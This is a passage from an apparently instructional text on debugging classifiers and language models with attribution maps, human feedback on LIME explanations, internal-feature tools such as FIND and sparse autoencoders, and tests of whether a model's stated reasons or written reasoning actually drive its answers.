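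The same methods were of little use for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the attribution maps for those images with maps from a model trained on the right labels. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A practitioner would see a sensible outline of a dog whether the model was trained on the wrong labels or the right ones.

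Then 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table below shows the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
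|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people noticed that the maps for the background model highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended the model. People rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may reflect the task. People might pay more attention to the explanation when they can't judge the answers themselves.

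Two years later, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a group that saw only predictions. They also told some of the 200 participants in advance that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. About half the participants had trained a model before. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that ranks the training examples by their influence. The median ratings use the same five-point scale.

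| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less favorable toward the faulty model than people who saw none, but their median rating of 3 means they were undecided. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. People who saw influential training examples gave the normal and faulty models the same median rating, so that method seems to have made them more cautious about both.

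The researchers' automated tests help explain the weak results. When the irrelevant signal was a visible tag and the image contained it, attribution methods usually highlighted it. If the image didn't contain the tag, the maps gave little sign of a problem. The methods performed poorly when the signal was a blurred background, even if the researchers knew what to look for. They also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

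To establish which models were faulty in the first place, the researchers used a rerun. They took images that the model had not assigned to class j, added the signal c, and measured how often the prediction switched to j:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl[f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\bigr]$$

Models above 0.85 counted as faulty and models below 0.1 as normal. The matched sentences apply the same idea to text. Practitioners who already suspect a particular signal can measure its effect this way without attribution. According to these experiments, attribution is of limited help to those who don't suspect a particular signal. They may do better by reading many failures and looking for what they have in common.

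Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution to check a suspicion, on inputs that contain the suspected signal and for the output that the signal is thought to make more likely. For the refund assistant, that means choosing prompts that contain the outdated policy and computing attributions for the wrong refund period in the answer, instead of looking through heat maps of ordinary conversations.

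Images differ from text, and some methods worked well on some text classifiers in the planted-shortcut tests described earlier. But those tests checked where the scores fell and did not measure whether a person would have found the bug. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), tests in which experts use attribution for their real work remain rare.

### Repairing text classifiers

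People have had more success when they could act on individual words. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, crowdworkers with no training in machine learning improved a classifier of newsgroup posts by looking at explanations of its predictions and marking words that should not have influenced the result. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other people. Ten people took part in the first round. Five more then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, which produced 50 new ones.

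People who saw posts selected to cover many of the classifier's important words produced better classifiers than people who saw a random selection. The first group removed about 200 words on average, compared with 157 for the second. Its members also agreed fairly well on which words to remove, since at least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words and all of them chose 68.

Several differences could explain why this worked when the image studies gave weak results. The crowdworkers only had to find irrelevant words, not judge the whole model. They could tell from a word's meaning whether it was relevant, and wrongly flagging a relevant word did little harm if the classifier had enough others to use. Retraining the classifier then tested their choices, whereas the testers in the image studies made a single decision and had no way to try it out.

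Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, survey methods in which people inspect explanations and give feedback that changes the model. They consider this approach helpful when biases or accidental patterns in the training data have produced a poor model.

Most teams that build on a large language model can't copy the method directly, because they can't remove "cabinet" from the model's vocabulary, and customers of a closed model can't retrain it on a cleaned dataset. The closest equivalent is removing retrieved documents. If explanations of many wrong answers point to the same outdated page, someone can delete the page and rerun the questions. As with the newsgroup posts, the sample should cover different kinds of questions so that one popular topic doesn't hide the others.

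### Tools built from internal features

Some tools help users find the causes of errors inside the model instead of in the prompt. *FIND* (2020) does this for text classifiers. It displays a word cloud for each internal feature, and people judge which class the words fit. If the feature supports a different class from the one they chose, or its words don't distinguish the classes, they can switch it off. *FIND* then sets the feature's connections to the output to zero and retrains the final layer on the original data. People therefore judge related words as a group, and the repair affects every input that activates the feature.

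A large language model has no such tidy list of features, because each number in its hidden state takes part in many computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover a list. It rewrites the hidden state h as a sum of learned directions d_k, and its training allows only a few of them to be active at once:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k a_k\, d_k$$

Here a_k is the strength of feature k and b is a constant. People or another model then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most. The name is a guess, like an interpretation of a heat map. To test it, the practitioner sets a_k to zero, lets the model continue and checks whether the output changes as expected from the name.

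In the cabinet example, such a tool might show whether information about the plural subject reaches the position just before the verb, which prompt edits can't show. If a feature for plural subjects is strongly active there even when the model writes "is", the information has arrived and the later layers give it too little weight. If the feature is inactive there, the information may have been lost earlier. This difference could help someone who can retrain or edit the model, but someone who can change only the prompt has the same options in both cases, and the matched sentences already show how often the error occurs.

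Participants who had been warned rejected the faulty model only when they used TCAV, which also works on internal activations. They had to supply the suspicious concept themselves, and in the automated tests TCAV failed to detect the blurred background even when the researchers supplied that concept. Naming the right concept is as hard as thinking of the right prompt edit, and editing a prompt doesn't require access to the weights.

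Changing a model's internals can still repair errors. Gu and colleagues, for example, edited neurons to correct code that used outdated library functions. A fair comparison for a product team would test such an edit against the simplest alternative, putting the library's current documentation in the prompt, on the same held-out tasks.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A practitioner can also ask the model why it gave the wrong answer, which takes one request and works with any product. The reply may be useful even if it isn't faithful, because it can suggest a hypothesis. If the model replies that it wrote "is" because "cabinet" is singular, this implies that changing the word to "cabinets" will produce "are". In the invented table, this happens after "keys" but not after "key", so the stated reason is at best incomplete.

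How well models identify the influential parts of their prompts seems to vary, as the earlier results for Granite-3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggested, so a team needs to test its own model:

1. Take 50 wrong answers, each from a prompt with ten retrieved passages.
2. In a new conversation, show the model the prompt and the answer, and ask which passage was most responsible.
3. Delete that passage from the original prompt, rerun the product and record whether the answer changes.
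4. Repeat with a passage chosen at random from the other nine.

Suppose the answer changes in 31 cases after deleting the named passage and in 6 after deleting the random one. The model's choices are then much better than chance, but in the other 19 cases deleting the passage it named doesn't change the answer. If the product samples its answers, some will change even without a deletion, so the team also needs to rerun the complete prompts to see how often that happens.

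Reasoning that the model writes before its answer needs a different test because, unlike a later justification, it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer and so can influence the result. The practitioner can change "The policy allows five days" to "The policy allows ten days" in the reasoning and let the model continue. If it still answers "five", the answer didn't depend on that sentence alone. If it answers "ten", the sentence mattered, but the reasoning may still leave out whatever led the model to write "five days". Deleting the outdated policy and running the whole prompt again would test whether that policy was the cause. Editing the reasoning requires a model that shows it and accepts an edited version, while editing the prompt works with any model.

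Asking the model which passage it used can also reduce the number of deletion tests. Deleting each of the ten passages in turn takes ten reruns per failure. A practitioner could instead ask first, delete the named passage, and, if the answer stays the same, try the other nine one at a time until it changes. With the invented success rate above, this takes about 5.4 requests on average. Because testing stops at the first passage that changes the answer, it can miss a second outdated policy in the same prompt.
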